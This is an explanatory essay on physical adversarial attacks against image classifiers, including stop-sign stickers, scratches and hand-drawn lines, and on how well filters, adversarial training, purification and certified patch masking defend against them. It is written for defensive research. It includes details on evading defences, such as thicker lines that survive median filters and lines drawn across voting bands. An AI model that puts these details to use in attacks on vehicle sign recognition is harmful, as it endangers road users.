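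The same drawings could test whether people recognise the shape. A separate group would see them without labels and write down what the classifier might have answered. If they rarely wrote "airplane" but the circles still beat the random strokes, the rule would explain the error even though people didn't recognise the shape.

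## Defence tests: what visibility gives a defender

A defender doesn't need to know why a black line fools a classifier to stop it. A visible line should be easier to stop than faint noise, because people can see it and a program can search for it, but this depends on the defence. A driver may notice stickers on a stop sign without suspecting an attack, and a filter that erases a thin scratch may leave a marker line in place. Test results also depend on whether the researchers tried an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and designs the perturbation to get past it.

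### Noticing a mark and suspecting an attack

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs with visible black and white stickers. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which people expect on signs and tend to ignore, so that the perturbation would "hide in the human psyche". They first computed a perturbation for the whole sign to find the most vulnerable areas, then confined the stickers to those areas.

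They photographed a stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. The table shows how often two sign classifiers classified it as the speed limit sign the attackers had chosen.

| Stickers | Classifier trained on | Chosen label | Photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the words "LOVE" and "HATE" | US signs | speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
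| abstract shapes | US signs | speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| abstract shapes | German signs and US stop signs | speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Neither classifier had a defence, and the researchers cropped the pictures to the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label less often, but still caused a misclassification in at least 90% of cases.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the stickers would not arouse suspicion, but they didn't test this on people. The claim is plausible, because a driver who notices the stickers can still read "STOP" and has no reason to think that a computer would read "45". People would surely notice the stickers in a detection test, but an inspector has the harder task of deciding whether they are an attack.

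Ordinary graffiti makes that decision unreliable. Suppose one marked sign in a thousand carries an attack, and an inspector flags 80% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless graffiti. Among a million marked signs, the inspector would flag 800 attacks and 99,900 harmless signs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A road authority can avoid this problem by cleaning every marked sign, whether or not it carries an attack. It couldn't do this if the attacks used noise that people can't see.

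There is some evidence on how physical attacks look to people, but it comes from cars, not signs. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 attacks. Twenty papers described their attacks as natural or stealthy, but 11 of them reported no experiment to support the claim.

Li and colleagues then recruited 126 people to rate 2,688 simulated street scenes. The cars were plain, had harmless paintwork or carried one of five attack patterns. Participants viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and rated how natural it looked on a five-point scale. Plain cars scored 3.93 on average, while the most natural-looking attack scored 2.77. Participants tended to give lower ratings when their gaze stayed on the car, which suggests the patterns attracted attention.

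Choosing a favourable distance, angle and light improved the ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from further away. The UPC attack looked more natural overall than the AdvCam attack, but AdvCam looked more natural at certain angles and at a distance of 10 metres. A close-up in a paper therefore does not reliably show what a passer-by would notice.

Even a low rating doesn't show that people thought someone had tampered with the car. They rated how natural the scenes looked, and a garish but harmless paint job could score badly too.

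Cleaning signs doesn't stop attacks that are placed elsewhere. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) distinguishes hiding attacks, which stop a system from detecting a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that isn't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) created appearing attacks that look like logos or street art. Someone could print them on a T-shirt or stick them to the back of a van. These attacks had a 97% success rate against the sign-recognition systems of two production car brands.

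In the user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants mistook patterns made by an earlier method for ordinary traffic signs. Those patterns kept features such as the word "STOP", so a driver could see why the car was braking. The newer method suppresses such features, so a driver would see the logo clearly but not know that the car had detected a stop sign.

Human inspection also requires someone to look at each image. Nobody checks every photograph sent to an online captioning service, such as the one that Giulivi and colleagues fooled with three scratches. A driver watches the road but isn't checking the signs for marks that could fool the car's computer.

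Attackers who disguise their marks are already adapting to human inspection, so the study by Li and colleagues is a partial test against adaptive attackers. Apparently no one has studied whether people who see hand-drawn strokes on a photograph or sign suspect an attack.

### Filtering the image

A program can clean every image before classifying it, without having to detect tampering. Giulivi and colleagues tried two standard cleaning methods on their adversarial scratches, which are one pixel wide.

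The first was a median filter, which replaced each pixel value with the median of the values in the three-by-three-pixel window around it. If a black vertical line one pixel wide crosses a grey wall, a window centred on the line contains three black pixels and six grey ones. The median is the fifth of the nine values in order of brightness, which is grey, so the line disappears. The filter also removes any equally thin detail that belongs in the picture, such as a cat's whisker.

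The second was JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds off the strength of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more heavily, especially for fine patterns. Rounding can erase faint noise, but a brightly coloured line produces strong patterns that mostly survive.

The researchers filtered the images that had fooled ResNet-50 and counted how many regained their correct label. They also filtered 1,000 ordinary photographs to measure how much filtering reduced accuracy. The third column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the original success rate by the share of images that stayed misclassified.

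| Filter | Attacked images that recovered | Attack success after filtering | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 97.9% | 76.7% |
| median, 3 × 3 | 77.1% | about 22% | 73.0% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 41.4% | about 57% | 74.4% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 32.6% | about 66% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 99 | 25.7% | about 73% | 76.1% |

The median filter did much better than JPEG, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The last row gives reason to distrust all the recovery rates, because JPEG at quality 99 hardly changes a picture, yet it reversed a quarter of the attacks. The attack program stops as soon as the label changes, so many of the scratches had probably only just changed it, and a tiny disturbance was enough to restore it. If the program kept searching for a more decisive error, its scratches would probably survive filtering more often.

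Giulivi and colleagues filtered finished attack images, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the filter. Adapting would be easy, because their attack program uses only the classifier's scores and could attack a classifier with a filter in front of it in the same way. An attacker could also draw thicker lines. If a line is two pixels wide, a three-by-three window centred on either column contains six black pixels out of nine, so the median is black. The researchers acknowledge that their filters may not work against extended versions of the attack, or against scratches designed to survive changes in pose and lighting.

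Lines that people copy by hand are usually thicker than the scratches. The curves in *Adversarial Doodles* are 1.5 pixels wide. If a vertical line of that width blackens one column of pixels and half-darkens the next, a window centred on either column contains three black pixels, three half-dark ones and three untouched ones, so the filter leaves a half-dark line two pixels wide.

A marker line two or three millimetres wide on an A4 print becomes about two or three pixels wide when the scan is reduced to 224 pixels across. Removing a three-pixel line takes a seven-by-seven window, which would also erase birds' legs and other details of that width. There appears to be no published test of either filter on hand-copied lines, though researchers who have the existing drawings could run one in minutes.

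### Training against more kinds of change

Defenders can also change the classifier instead of the image. In the usual form of adversarial training, the procedure looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even for the worst perturbation δ:

min over θ of E[max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)], with no value in δ larger than ε

Adversarial training may make a model robust, but only to changes like those used in training. A black line across a mid-grey area changes pixel values sixteen times as much as a training budget of 8/255 allows.

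A weighted sum of pixel values shows why robustness to small changes need not extend to a drawn line. A pixel-level perturbation can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With ε = 8/255 and a sum of 100, the shift is at most 3.1, however the weights are distributed. A black line that lowers 600 values by 0.5 can shift the score by at most 0.2 if the weights are spread evenly over all 150,528 values, but by up to 50 if they are concentrated on the 600 under the line. Both models are equally robust to the pixel-level attack, so a test at 8/255 doesn't show which one is vulnerable to the line.

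*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) measured how well adversarial training carries over to other attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes and built a benchmark from six attacks that a defender would not normally train against. One limits the sum of the pixel changes, one warps the image, and one changes the strengths of the wave patterns in a JPEG file. The other three add fog, snow or a textured pattern called Gabor noise. Snow is the closest to drawn strokes because its flakes cover small parts of the picture, but the attacker controls only their brightness and direction, not their positions.

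The benchmark compares each classifier with classifiers trained specifically against the attack in question. For attack A at six strengths, the score is

100 × (sum of the classifier's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from training against A)

A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as if its makers had known about the attack. The last column below gives the average over the six attacks.

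| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Score against pixel-level (L∞) attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, most successful budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against small pixel changes gives some protection against other attacks. But raising the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 improved the pixel-level score while lowering the average score against the other six attacks. A team that reported only the pixel-level score would think it had made the classifier safer.

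Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover more attacks by changing the limit in the training formula. Their perceptual adversarial training allows any perturbation that keeps the image within a certain LPIPS distance of the original, however much individual pixels change. The training examples can therefore include slight shifts in colour or shape as well as noise. In one version, the classifier being trained also computes the distance, so the measure changes as the classifier learns. In the other, a separate AlexNet computes it.

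They tested the classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks: L∞ and L2 perturbations, changes to JPEG patterns, slight warping and recolouring. A photograph counts towards the last column only if the classifier resists all five.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | Warping | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ perturbations | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
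| L2 perturbations | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS-limited perturbations, first version | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

The model trained with LPIPS more than doubled the next-best result against all five attacks, though it had trained on none of them. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 16.5 percentage points. The researchers' own Lagrangian Perceptual Attack reduced the model's accuracy to 2.4%.

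In both studies, the attacker had the trained classifier's weights and could exploit any weaknesses the training had left. But neither study tested drawn lines. Laidlaw and colleagues explicitly exclude visible patches from the changes they defend against, and a black line should be excluded for the same reason. Visibility works against the defender here because the training covers changes that people would hardly notice, so an attacker can escape it by making an obvious one.

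A defender could train on drawings instead. The 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* describes a detector trained partly on adversarial patches, but notes that defences for traffic signs have received far less attention than attacks. No one appears to have published results for a classifier trained on doodles or tags and then attacked with new ones.

### Newer cleaning methods and "unknown" attacks

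Recent work has also replaced fixed filters with purification, in which a program reconstructs a clean version of the image before the classifier labels it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares purification with adversarial training, including the method by Laidlaw and colleagues. It reports that purification works better against perturbations measured by a different norm from the one used in training. When several attacks share a limit of 8/255, adversarial training generalises better than earlier purification methods.

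The paper proposes its own purification method, so the researchers had a stake in the first result. It also describes a weakness of purifiers that rely on a trained image generator. When a generator trained on CIFAR-10 cleaned images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with ten times as many classes, accuracy fell substantially even without an attack. The proposed method avoids this by using only the image it receives. The tests include an attack that averages over a defence's random steps, so they partly account for attackers who adapt to the defence.

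Results on easy images can understate how much accuracy is lost by cleaning. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested compression defences on Imagenette, which has only ten classes, and then on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On Imagenette, the effective defences kept accuracy almost constant as the perturbation budget grew. On ImageNet, accuracy fell more noticeably as the budget grew, and all the defences reduced accuracy on unattacked images more than they had on Imagenette.

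An attack described as "unknown" can still make a familiar kind of change to the image. *MAPE* (2026) tests defences against attacks that were absent from their training, such as the fast gradient sign method and several multi-step methods. But every attack keeps to the same L∞ budget of 8/255, so the unknown part is how the attacker searches for the perturbation. The perturbations were also made using ordinary classifiers in place of the defended system, so the paper tests whether attacks transfer to the defence, not whether it withstands an attacker who targets it directly.

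None of the results in these three papers concern drawn strokes. A purifier that removes faint noise might well keep a black line, because ordinary photographs contain cables, masts and railings that a good reconstruction has to preserve.

### Masking a compact patch

A defence that removes or hides an adversarial patch has to find it first, and an attacker can try to prevent that. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2020 that attackers with full access to the model could break most existing patch-cleaning defences with simple attacks. They proposed a certified defence, which proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a given image. Within its assumptions, the proof holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence and adapts to it.

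In one design, published by Levine and Feizi in 2020, the classifier receives only a narrow band of the image at a time. Each band gets one vote, and the label with the most votes becomes the output. Suppose the bands are 25 pixels wide and start at each of an image's 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, touches 32 + 25 − 1 = 56 bands. At worst, it switches 56 votes from the correct label to one other label, which cuts the lead by 112. If the correct label leads by more than 112 votes, no patch of that size can change the result, wherever the attacker puts it.

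Another design, PatchCleanser, covers part of the image with a mask and classifies the rest, then repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the answers disagree, the defence tests each minority answer by adding a second mask in every position, and accepts that answer only if it stays the same each time. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer.

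The proof requires the classifier to label the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong minority answer fails the test because one of the second masks hides the patch, and the classifier then gives the correct label. If the majority is wrong, the correct answer is in the minority and passes because its first mask already hides the patch.

Both proofs assume that the perturbation fits inside one compact region. A horizontal line 133 pixels long and 1.5 pixels wide has only a fifth of the patch's area, but it touches 133 + 25 − 1 = 157 bands. This could cut the lead by up to 314 votes. There are only 224 bands, so no lead is large enough for a proof. A vertical line of the same size touches about 26 bands and is easier to certify against than the patch, so an attacker who knew the direction of the bands would draw across them.

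Masks have a similar problem. A diagonal line 133 pixels long needs a square mask about 94 pixels wide, which covers 18% of the image. A single mask over three lines in different parts of the image could cover nearly all of it. With a separate mask for each line, a proof of the same kind would require the classifier to recognise the image under as many as six large masks.

The defence might still work without a proof. A thin line changes little in any one band, and many bands might keep voting for the correct label. To find out, researchers would have to design lines specifically to fool the band classifier and count how often they succeed.

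Because the lines are visible, a simpler defence is to find them and paint over them. Painting over the misleading sticky notes described earlier worked, but the researchers knew where the writing was. A program would have to distinguish a marker line from a mast or a whisker. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to hide the lines by using colours from the photograph itself. Against an undefended classifier, limiting scratches to those colours made them only somewhat less effective. There appears to be no published test of masking, certified or otherwise, on hand-drawn strokes.
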